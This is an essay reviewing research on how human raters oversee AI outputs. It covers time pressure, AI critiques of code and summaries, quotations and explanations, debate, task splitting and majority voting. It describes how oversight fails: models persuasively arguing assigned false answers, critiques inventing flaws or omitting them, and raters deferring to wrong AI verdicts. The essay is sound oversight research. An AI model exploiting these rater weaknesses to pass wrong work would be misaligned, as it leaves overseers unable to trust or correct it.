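When the mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they believed the harsh one came from an AI system. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. A mark that is too harsh is closer to a false rejection than to a false acceptance, so the experiment provides no evidence that people pass more bad work when they think an AI system has approved it.

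Under both labels, teachers' marks were on average between about 1.4 and 1.9 points off, even though a checklist gave them the answer and nobody was hurrying them. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three points off. The suggestion probably pulled their marks toward it, but no group marked the same work without one, so some of the distance may reflect ordinary disagreement about how to mark.

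Expertise did not reliably protect teachers from the AI label's influence. The label had a clear effect on teachers with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, and a small, uncertain effect on teachers with only a bachelor's degree. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't good evidence that better-educated teachers defer more. They attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI system as more competent, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones.

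*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A confident wrong verdict could therefore do harm by leading raters to spend less time on the task, even if they are generally sceptical of AI.

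### Do convincing errors gain most on hard questions?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer. Undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Each conversation was limited to five minutes.

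In two of the experiments, the last conversation was about a question the student had been least sure about, and the model always disagreed with the student. In a third experiment, it was about the question the student had been most sure about and had answered correctly. The table compares students who never learned whether the model's earlier advice was correct.

| Last question | Switched to the model's answer | Expected to switch by chance | Confidence moved toward the model |
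|---|---|---|---|
| Least sure (23% confident) | 88–90% | about 39% | 43–46 points |
| Most sure, and right (95% confident) | 38–48% | 2–3% | 35–42 points |

Students switched answers about twice as often when they were unsure, but unsure people often switch anyway. After subtracting chance switching, the model's effect was about 50 points on the questions students were least sure about and 40 on those they were most sure about. Students who start out sure also have further to move on the confidence scale. So the model changed more answers on questions that felt hard, but it was also surprisingly effective at getting students to abandon things they knew.

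The bigger difference was whether being right helped the model. In the first conversation, about a question the student felt sure of, the model won students over 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions students were least sure of, Jones and colleagues found no advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, the model won 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Students could partly tell good arguments from bad, but only when they knew something about the question. When they knew little, the arguments felt informative but gave them almost no evidence about which answer was right. Average confidence on those questions rose from 21% to 76% in the first experiment, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

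A shortage of time does not explain this, because conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The students took part for course credit and could end a conversation early, so a paid rater might probe further. Confidence is also only a rough measure of difficulty, since people can be sure of a wrong answer to a hard question.

The third experiment also separates the effect of the argument from the effect of its source. Some students saw only a message in which "the LLM Assistant" stated an answer with no reasons. Across all conditions, 17% of these students switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

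In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people rate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, raters relied more on fluency and structure and let well-written wrong answers pass. The researchers changed the rating forms along with the tasks, so the forms could also have caused the shift, as could fatigue.

Raters might resist convincing errors better if they settled on their own answer before reading the model's. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this on AI judges shown persuasive explanations. Telling them to answer the question first raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25%, though the effects varied between models. Committing to an answer first may not be enough for people, since the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments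 had all done so before the model changed their minds.

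## Rating a critique instead of an answer

A rater who can't find the flaw in a convincing answer may do better if someone points it out. Developers therefore train models to write critiques, and ask raters to judge them. But critiques can also contain mistakes. A rater may reject a correct answer because the critique invented a flaw, or accept a wrong one because the critique left out a serious flaw. Raters can often catch an invented flaw in a few minutes, but noticing an omission can take as long as reviewing the answer from scratch.

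### What the rater has to check

To judge a critique properly, a rater has to understand the output it criticises, check that each alleged flaw is real (validity), decide how much each flaw matters (importance), and look for flaws the critique missed (completeness).

The first three steps can be quick when the critique points to a specific place. A rater checking the critique "Line 48 counts the due date as a day late" needs to understand only that line and what the program is for. They can test the claim with one example and ask who would be overcharged.

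Completeness has no such shortcut, because a critique can't point to what it left out. The rater has to search the whole output as if there were no critique. Suppose it takes *u* minutes to understand what a program is for, *c* minutes to check and weigh each alleged flaw, and *r* minutes to review each line. Judging a critique that names *k* flaws in a program of *N* lines then takes

time = *u* + *kc* + *Nr*.

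The time for validity and importance, *u* + *kc*, depends on how many flaws the critique alleges. The time for completeness, *Nr*, depends on how long the program is. With *u* = 1, *c* = 2 and *r* = 0.2 (five lines a minute), a critique that names two flaws in a 200-line program needs 5 minutes for validity and importance and 40 for completeness. For a 2,000-line program the figures are 5 and 400. (In practice *c* grows too, since a claim about one line can depend on code elsewhere.)

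### A 200-line example

Suppose a library uses a 200-line program to charge late fees, and the program has two bugs. First, it counts the due date as a late day. Second, when a member renews a book, it updates the due date in one table but not in the table it uses to calculate the fee. A critique of the program identifies the first bug but misses the second. It also includes a false claim that the program crashes for members with no loans, when an earlier line actually skips those members.

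A rater with two minutes learns what the program is for, confirms the due-date bug and has to guess about the crash. With ten minutes, they can check both claims and then read 25 more lines. With an hour, they can read everything and run some tests.

Even a full reading may not reveal the renewal bug. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines and asked 29 developers to review them. The developers spent roughly 40 minutes on each review, and those working without help found a median of half the planted problems. The table therefore uses a 50% chance that a full reading reveals the missed bug, and a proportionally smaller chance for a partial reading. All the table's figures are illustrative.

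| Time | Confirms the real bug | Sees that the crash is invented | Finds the missed bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 80% | 50% | about 0% |
| 10 minutes | 95% | 85% | 6% |
| 60 minutes | 98% | 95% | 50% |

Cutting the rater's time from an hour to ten minutes makes judgments of validity modestly worse, but leaves the rater almost no chance of noticing that the critique is incomplete. The 6% estimate is too high, because the renewal bug involves two places in the code and neither looks wrong alone. If the rater has to read both, the chance of finding the bug after reading 25 lines is below 1%. The rater may not realise how little they have checked, and having seen no other bug, they will probably mark the critique as complete.

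### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries. Contractors read a summary of one aspect of a text and listed every flaw they could find. In half the cases, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any with a click.

The contractors had no time limit. The researchers told them to take long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, and they took up to about ten minutes. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, so ten minutes is about enough to read one once.

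Contractors found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had help. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Those writers later checked whether the contractors had found it and whether the other criticisms were valid.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

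The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but contractors made more criticisms in total. The figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, so contractors adopted some invented or mistaken criticisms along with the valid ones.

Completeness was a much bigger problem. Contractors missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws when they worked alone and more than half when they had help. They chose when to stop looking, so the study can't show how many more flaws they would have found if they had spent an hour.

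Critiques were also no easier to compare than summaries. Raters agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two answers was better.

### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to critique code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one. Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They used seven-point scales to rate whether each critique identified the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or "fake" problems, and how good it was overall.

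Planting a bug makes part of the completeness question easy, because the rater has a description of the bug and only needs to check whether the critique mentions it. Raters agreed most on that question. When they compared critiques of real low-rated answers, with no bug description to refer to, they often disagreed about which was better. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they expected raters to struggle with obscure claims and with important problems that a critique missed. But the description only helps raters notice when a critique misses the planted bug, and they still have to search for any other problems it missed.

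The critiques also took time to read. In the training data, a model's critique was on average about three quarters as long as the answer it criticised, so a rater comparing four critiques could easily have to read more critique than code.

McAleese and colleagues report that contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique, but they don't report how long people took to rate one. Although the contractors could run the code and look things up, they caught far fewer planted bugs than the model did. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. More time might have helped with the short reviews, but the contractors had already chosen to stop.

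Contractors who started from the model's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, and raters preferred the assisted critiques 60% of the time. The assisted contractors deleted many of the model's comments, but their critiques contained more nitpicks and invented problems than unaided ones, though fewer than the model's own. So they left in some of the problems the model had invented.

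The critic also found problems that earlier raters had missed. When it flagged a possible flaw in an answer that one person had rated flawless, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the flaw substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had flagged a problem.

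In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell strongly as the problems got harder. Critiques did not help significantly, because the critic could not find the bugs either. When OpenAI announced the critic, it said that it had trained the model on quite short answers, and that people would need other methods for long and complex tasks.

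### Looking where the critique points

Raters could use the time they save on judging validity to search for omissions, but the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study did little of this. They reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a review by ChatGPT, and they kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. ChatGPT's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted problems. The developers' final versions of those reviews identified a median of 50%, no more than when they worked alone. Developers also commented on more of the code when working alone, with comments on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review.

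The ChatGPT reviews saved no time, and neither did a third kind of review, which named every planted problem and which the researchers passed off as automated. Developers given this complete list, which named about four problems per program, submitted reviews with an average of 9.6 problems, so they had also been searching for more. The lack of time saved therefore doesn't show that checking validity is slow. Measuring that would require timing the checking and the searching separately.

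Extra time does not guarantee a better search. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers looked longer at code they believed an AI had written, although people had written all of it. Their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough review.

A critique can be mostly valid and still miss nearly everything important. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 real software changes, each with a known defect. Model judges classed 78% of the comments from one commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third. A rater who checked only the comments would probably rate Gemini Code Assist highly.

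### Experts judging criticisms of research papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of people rating critiques of long texts, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They split reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms, some by human reviewers and some by three AI models. Then 45 scientists from matching fields judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it was significant, and if it was significant, whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

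The scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms, or about seven minutes per rating. The average paper has 8,820 words and takes 35 minutes to read, but each scientist could spread that reading time over about 35 criticisms of the same paper. Someone judging a single criticism might first need to spend most of the 35 minutes reading, unless the criticism pointed to a particular passage.

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms:

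| Judgment | Ratings compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| Significance, three levels | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Evidence sufficient or not | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Validity looks much easier to judge than importance partly because most criticisms were correct, so two scientists who approved nearly everything would often agree by chance. The kappa for correctness implies a chance agreement of about 80%. If both scientists called about the same share of criticisms incorrect, then when one did so, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance and gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The two statistics are compatible because experts usually agree that a sound criticism is sound but often disagree about which ones are false.

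Disagreement about importance probably reflects differences in taste as well as lack of time. Tufano and colleagues had two experienced developers grade the severity of code problems on a three-point scale. The developers' agreement was also weak (a weighted kappa of 0.32), though for only 5% of the problems did one choose the lowest grade and the other the highest. On Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, three expert developers labelled 60 comments, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

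Kim and colleagues asked for optional notes on what other reviewers had missed, but not for a completeness score, which would have been hard to give. One human reviewer's list covered only about 26% of another's criticisms of the same paper, and three AI reviewers together covered 46%. About 26% of the AI models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Because reviews overlap so little, nobody has a full list of a paper's flaws against which to judge whether a critique is complete.

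### Harder questions

It is less clear how an item's difficulty affects judgments of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They argue that a critique should be easier to judge than the work itself because it has already picked out the key steps, for instance in a long proof. They tested this on multiple-choice exam questions rather than proofs, with 64 questions per test. Their 32 participants answered with no help, after seeing two worked answers, or after seeing two answers and two critiques of them.

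| Questions | Who wrote the answers and critiques | Alone | With answers | With answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, easier | People | 66% | 83% | 91% |
| Maths, harder | Smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% |
| Maths, harder | Larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% |
| English, easier | People | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| English, harder | Smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% |
| English, harder | Larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% |

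In maths, critiques added 8 points on the easier questions and 2 or 3 on the harder ones. There was no such pattern in English. One question is worth 1.6 points, so most of these differences come from only a few questions and could be due to chance. The harder questions also had answers and critiques written by models instead of people, so the comparison mixes the effects of difficulty and authorship.

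The study had a nominal limit of 20 minutes per question, but participants averaged 21 to 25 minutes on most versions of the harder maths because the researchers enforced deadlines for whole batches of questions. The study therefore provides little evidence about time pressure. The researchers also scored the final answer, so a participant could ignore a bad critique, or fail to notice what the critique had missed, and still get full marks.

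### Is checking easier than producing?

Many proposals for overseeing AI assume that checking work is easier than doing it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug, which is easier to verify than to find. They compare this to the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, where a proposed solution is quick to check even if it is hard to find. If checking were always easier, raters could handle very hard outputs by having models find the flaws and then confirming those flaws themselves. That argument depends on several premises, each of which sometimes fails.

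One premise of rating a critique instead of an answer is that a short piece of evidence can settle whether the critique is right. A line number and a failing test can show that a program has a bug, but usually no short piece of evidence can show that it has no others. Some real flaws also lack a short demonstration. McAleese and colleagues point out that a complex bug can be spread over many lines. Saunders and colleagues point out that judging a plan for climate change may raise economic questions as hard as the original question.

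Defenders of the idea can reply that the rater never has to judge completeness. If a critic can find any flaw, the rater only has to check the flaws it names, and if none of them is real, the answer is sound. This is a good reply in theory, but it moves the work of a full review from the rater to the critic, and current evidence suggests that critics don't yet do that work reliably. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, the best AI reviewers missed about two thirds of the known defects. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their model could recognise some poor summaries without being able to say what was wrong with them.

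The rater must also understand the critique's evidence, which can be as specialised as the code. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a program that encrypts messages. The critic's comments include warnings that the program imports a library under a name that could clash with an outdated one, and that it discards a tag needed to detect tampering. At least one of the critic's comments on this program is invented, but a rater who doesn't know cryptography would find it hard to tell which.

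Checking is also easier than producing only when the checker has comparable ability and enough time. People who compare the two usually imagine one person doing both. In the 20-minute coding test, the researchers sampled many attempts from a model to get a correct solution to each hard problem, and the raters then had to judge that solution without running it. Checking a solution may well have been easier than writing one and still have taken more than 20 minutes.

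Finally, the rater has to check the critique rather than trust it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with AI models as judges, on code and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly by reducing false acceptances, which fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critique. Human raters may also check less when they have a critique. Tufano and colleagues' finding that developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points is consistent with that, but most of those points may have been sound, and the study did not plant false ones to test whether developers would reject them.

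## Whether assistance can replace a rater's time

Critiques are only one way to help a rater. Suppose someone has ten minutes to check whether a 60-page lease lets a tenant keep a dog. An assistant could quote clause 14, which bans pets. It could answer "no" and explain why. Or it could split the question into smaller ones, such as whether the lease makes exceptions and whether a later amendment changed it.

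Quoting the relevant clause saves the rater from searching for it, but the rater may not realise that the assistant left out clause 31, which allows small dogs. Giving a verdict with reasons also saves the rater from having to work out the answer, and it can make up for legal knowledge they lack. However, they may accept a wrong verdict that they would have rejected on their own. Splitting the question into smaller ones shortens each piece of reasoning and lets the rater pass the legal parts to a lawyer. But the list may omit a question that matters, or the rater may combine correct answers wrongly.

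### Quotations and explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared giving people evidence with giving them a verdict. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, which other people had written to be misleading. Half the claims were false, and there was no time limit. Some workers saw only the claim, some saw it with ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw it with a short explanation by ChatGPT of why it was true or false.

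| Help | Accuracy | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

The explanations cut workers' time by 60% without lowering average accuracy, but people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so workers would have scored slightly higher by believing it every time. If the accuracies in the two middle columns stayed the same, explanations would beat passages only when the model was right more than about 70% of the time. A model is less likely to be that reliable on hard items, where raters most want help.

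Showing explanations for both answers reduced this over-reliance, but accuracy was no better than with passages alone. Combining passages with a single explanation didn't improve on passages alone either.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a larger comparison at Google DeepMind. Raters checked single sentences from AI answers for factual accuracy and could search the web. The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time. Unaided raters scored 69.3% on these sentences, while raters who also saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations scored 73.3%. Of the nine kinds of help tested, only this one significantly raised accuracy.

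When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters shown the quotations were 79% accurate, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no detectable harm (64% compared with 62%). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

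In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores lowered accuracy. The quotations may have made up for search skills that the raters had not yet learned. A project that tests an assistant only on newcomers could therefore overestimate how much it will help experienced raters.

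People also seem to want the evidence behind an AI system's output. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants treated that evidence as the most important consideration, whether or not they also saw an explanation.

### Four minutes for 55 pages

Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court are a real-world example of reviewers who are severely short of time. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment to whoever brought it. Staff review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year in debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request. A case file has about 55 pages, which leaves just over four seconds per page. Trained law students who labelled cases for the researchers took 14.1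 minutes per case.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have barred judgment, such as the company suing too late or not showing that it owned the debt. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had major defects. The audit can't show how many of these false acceptances were due to lack of time, because court staff also lacked the explicit checklist that the annotators used.

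Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements and cites the relevant lines in the file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Both groups used the same checklist and had ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (about 94%, compared with 88% without it) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. This implies about 4.3 minutes per case with help and 5.8 without, so the assisted students worked nearly as fast as court staff.

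The accuracy figure needs care, because the cases met 94% of the requirements. The reported precision and recall imply roughly these counts across the 204 reviews in each group:

| Reviewer | Unmet requirements caught (of 89) | Met requirements rejected (of 1,339) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 67 | 144 | 88% |
| Student with assistant | 75 | 77 | 94% |
| Someone who passes everything | 0 | 0 | 94% |

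Assisted students were no more accurate than someone who approved every requirement unread, but they were far more useful because they caught most of the defects. Compared with unaided students, they caught only about eight more defects, six of them on a single requirement, and nearly nine tenths of the errors they avoided were false rejections. But missed defects and false rejections both fell, so the assistant improved students' sensitivity and did not simply make them more lenient.

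When the ten minutes ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. This probably affected the unaided students more, since they were slower. It would have raised their overall accuracy, because "satisfied" is right 94% of the time and their own verdicts were right 88% of the time. It would also have caused them to miss some defects they might have found. The rule therefore tends to understate the assistant's effect on accuracy and overstate its effect on catching defects. This bias is probably small, because unaided students finished well within the limit on average.

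Students sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the assistant alone agreed with the gold labels on about 93% of requirements, so the students added only about one point to its accuracy, a difference that was not shown to be statistically significant. (Two trained annotators agreed with each other about 95% of the time, which left little room to do better.)

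The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact. Errors fell by 62% on the balance of the debt, 48% on the debtor's address and 47% on the date of the last payment, and each took about a third less time. The chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, took 18% less time, but this difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the citations accounted for much of the benefit, although no group saw citations without recommendations.

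These students had less experience than court staff and were much more inclined to reject. With a four-minute limit, unaided reviewers would have less time to search, so the assistant might improve accuracy more and save less time. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the court files, raters could often answer a question from one highlighted line. *Confirmation bias* tested help on questions where raters also lacked the necessary knowledge, in contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). Each question had two options, and an AI model was right on three quarters of the questions. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

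In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, taking a median of about seven minutes per question. They gave an initial answer, talked to the model and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. People who had read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The arguments did not significantly change how much accuracy improved, but they seemed to help on questions the model got wrong.

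The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the model, to guide their research. This guidance did not help:

| Help | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
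| Model's answer and web search | 106 in both groups with the model's answer | 74% |
| The same, with research guidance | | 73% |
| Web search only | 10 | 73% |

At 20 minutes per verdict, the 106 participants spent about 1,700 hours in total, and their verdicts were no more accurate than accepting every answer the model gave.

The model's answer and the web search were each useful separately but, surprisingly, no better together. The accumulation model suggests that people would have scored about 80% if their own research had been independent of the model's errors and they had weighed it sensibly against the model's answer. Instead, research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and in those cases the evidence rate was negative on average. The researchers suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any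 of its claims.

Poor guidance may be part of the explanation. Experts thought only about 40% of the model's suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, guidance significantly lowered accuracy (72% with it, 74% without). The other 39 could earn $15 per correct answer and had explicit permission to search for longer. Guidance made no difference to their accuracy, and few of them used the extra time.

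Two of the ten people who worked without the model scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw its answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered good researchers' scores, but skill clearly mattered more than the guidance.

The same researchers also reanalysed the MMLU conversations in which Bowman and colleagues had found gains from a chat assistant. People who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the subject and deferring to the assistant when they didn't, which works only while raters know things the model does not.

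I think the difference from the court study comes mainly from whether the rater can judge the evidence. A law student who sees the date of a last payment can tell whether it matches the complaint. Someone who finds a web page about Lojban grammar may not know whether it proves a translation right or wrong. The studies also differed in training, tasks and participants, so this explanation needs a direct test.

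### Hearing both sides

Showing people both sides might help if they tend to look for support for the first verdict they see. The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. In its basic debate condition, 92 people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so the whole debate took less than three minutes to read. Another 80 people questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

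About half of the people in the debate condition held a false belief about the broader topic, for example that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the sample this way to see whether debate corrected mistakes more often than it created them.

| Help | Belief about the broader topic | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 61.7% | 70.2% |
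| Debate | False | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| One-sided adviser | Correct | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| One-sided adviser | False | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Debate led 19 people to switch from the wrong answer to the right one and four to switch from right to wrong, which accounts for the overall rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the one-sided adviser, people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

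The 16-point gain is probably somewhat higher than a typical group would see, because these 92 people started with unusually low accuracy. In two other conditions, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three conditions, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% among 324 people. That gain of about ten points is worthwhile for a few minutes of reading, but two in five verdicts were still wrong. The researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts check them, so some of the remaining errors could be due to incorrect gold labels.

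A debate may add little when raters can search for themselves. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters opposing cases from their fact-checker, and this neither helped when its original verdict was right nor hurt when it was wrong. Participants in the October study were not allowed to consult outside sources, so they had more to learn from the debaters.

### Splitting the task

Splitting a task into steps could save far more time than any of these methods. Suppose a supermarket receipt has 100 lines and one assistant writes a running total beside each. A second assistant looks for a mistake and points to line 48. The rater only has to add the price on line 48 to the total on line 47 and compare the result with the total on line 48, however long the receipt is.

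*Debate is efficient with your time* generalises this idea. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

yes-or-no entries, which is about 23 for a million steps. About 20 of them identify the disputed step, and the other three are the step's two inputs and its result. As with critiques, this works only if the second debater finds the mistake and the judge can check it.

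Many real questions have no single step that settles them, so a rater has to judge every part, and small error rates add up. In the court study, unaided students judged each requirement with about 88% accuracy on average. If errors on the seven requirements were independent, unaided students would get all seven right in only about 42% of cases, and assisted students in about 63%.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested splitting with human raters on the questions where an AI model had been least confident. The model broke each question into parts and answered them. A person then answered the parts where the model's confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. Compared with unaided people, accuracy rose by 25 points on QuALITY, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on a set of questions that require web search. Each gain was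 measured on at most about 30 questions, and people also saw the model's proposed answers to the parts, so splitting may not explain all of the improvement.

Splitting the question into parts brought no gain on three tasks that involved detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had broken down the content of a conversation, when the rater needed to judge whether a speaker was acting deceptively. A person could answer every part correctly and learn nothing about the original question.

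Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a more general objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider how people could judge whether a large body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. A rater could split this into smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, but experts may disagree about that too, so the hard judgement remains. They accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often that is true for this kind of research.

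Combining the parts can be just as hard. Suppose ten safety studies each have a 30% chance of missing a serious danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would miss the danger if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. Ten raters could each judge one study's result correctly and still miss the shared assumption, because none of them compares the studies.

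## More minutes per item or more raters per item

Suppose a project has 30 minutes of rater time for each item. It can give one person all 30 minutes, or ask three people to spend ten minutes each and take the majority verdict. Three raters help if they make different mistakes, because two who are right outvote one who is wrong. They don't help with a shared error, a mistake that most raters make on the same item. The majority verdict is then wrong, and the extra votes make it look more certain.

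### When voting helps

Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of correctly accepting or rejecting any item, and one rater's mistakes are independent of another's. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

Five raters reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that the accuracy of such a vote approaches 100% as the group grows, as long as each voter is right more than half the time.

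Real items are not equally hard. Suppose raters are 90% accurate on half the items and 40% accurate on the other half, so their average is 65%. With three votes,

easy items: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

hard items: 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2%

and the average is 66.2%. More votes make it worse:

| Raters per item | Easy items | Hard items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
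| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| Without limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Adding votes beyond the third improves accuracy only slightly on the easy items and makes a wrong verdict increasingly likely on the hard ones. Someone who knew only the 65% average and assumed that raters' errors were independent would expect nine raters to score 83%, which is 20 points too high.

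Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* why independence is hard to achieve. Voters who never speak to each other still see the same misleading evidence, so their mistakes coincide. Their votes may be independent on any given problem, but on some problems most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Larger groups still do better overall if problems at each accuracy level above 50% are at least as common as problems equally far below it (60% and 40%, for instance). The set in the table doesn't meet this condition, because it has 40% items but no 60% items.

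A formula in Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, converts *n* raters into an equivalent number of independent ones,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*),

where *γ* is the correlation between two raters' being right. In the table's example *γ* is about 0.27, so nine raters are worth 2.8 independent ones, and no group is worth more than 3.6. Even this is generous. The formula describes how widely vote shares scatter, not how often the majority is right, and three independent raters at 65% would score 72%.

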